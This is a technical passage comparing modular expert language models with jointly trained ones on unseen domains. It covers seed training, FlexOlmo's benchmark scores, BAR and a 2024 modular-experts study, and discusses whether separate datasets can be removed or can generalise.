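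An unfamiliar domain seems to need a combination of experts. According to the paper's text, the single best-matching expert did no better, for larger models, than an equal average of all eight experts' parameters. This must refer to unseen domains, because the single expert did much better than the average on the training domains. On unseen domains, the equal average had a perplexity of 19.5 at the largest size, compared with 18.4 for the joint model and 16.3 for the ensemble.

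Of the models in these papers, the experts without a shared seed come closest to a model built only from separate datasets. They roughly matched the joint model on unseen domains, performing better at two sizes, worse at one and the same at one. The shared seed, which was trained on data from all eight domains for half of the training steps, accounts for most of the ensemble's advantage at the three larger sizes. Performance on unseen domains was best when 50% to 80% of the training went to the seed.

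Training the seed on all the domains helps with unseen domains but makes a dataset harder to remove, because deleting its expert doesn't affect the seed. A seed trained on a single separate source may be a reasonable compromise. With the smallest models, perplexity on the unseen domains was 22.7 with a seed trained on all eight domains, 23.2 with one trained on Wikipedia and 25.5 for the joint model.

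The ensemble had some help in this test because the team set its starting weights, $\pi_j$, using 100 passages (about 100,000 tokens) from each unseen domain. No model trained on those passages, but the joint model had no comparable way to use them. The training data also included general web text, so few of the test domains can have been completely unfamiliar.

FlexOlmo's results provide weaker evidence, from general tests that don't correspond to any one dataset. These scores are for the version with four experts.

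| General tests | Public model | Best specialist alone | All four experts | Joint, equal compute | Joint, twice the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 68.4 | 63.8 | 71.0 | 68.0 | 73.3 |
| Five question-answering tests | 58.8 | 52.8 | 59.8 | 53.8 | 60.2 |

Again, a single specialist does worse than the joint model, but several experts together do better at equal compute. The four experts beat the public model by only 1 to 3 points, though, so the public model already had most of their ability on these tests. BAR shows even less transfer. Its four experts left general knowledge almost unchanged, at 28.4 compared with 28.5, and raised reasoning by one point.

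Schafhalter, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Multi-Domain Adaptation of Language Models Using Modular Experts*, trained mathematics and code experts beside a frozen general model, then fine-tuned the experts together. They tested the combined model on English literature, which neither expert had trained on. It predicted 49.5% of the next tokens correctly, compared with 48.0% for a model with all its weights fine-tuned. But a version whose two experts had no separate training beforehand did equally well, so the advantage seems to come from the frozen model. That model had probably already learned from plenty of English prose, so the test mainly measures how much a model forgets during fine-tuning.

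Like GEOM with its pretrained feature extractor, FlexOlmo adds specialised datasets to a model that has already learned from a large corpus, so it can't show whether they could replace that corpus. However, a researcher can run a leave-one-domain-out test on FlexOlmo without training anything, by deleting each expert in turn and testing the rest on the missing domain. One round of this test, deleting the news expert, has been published. Deleting the creative writing expert would be more informative, because the team filtered creative writing out of the public data and the public model is much worse at it than the specialist.
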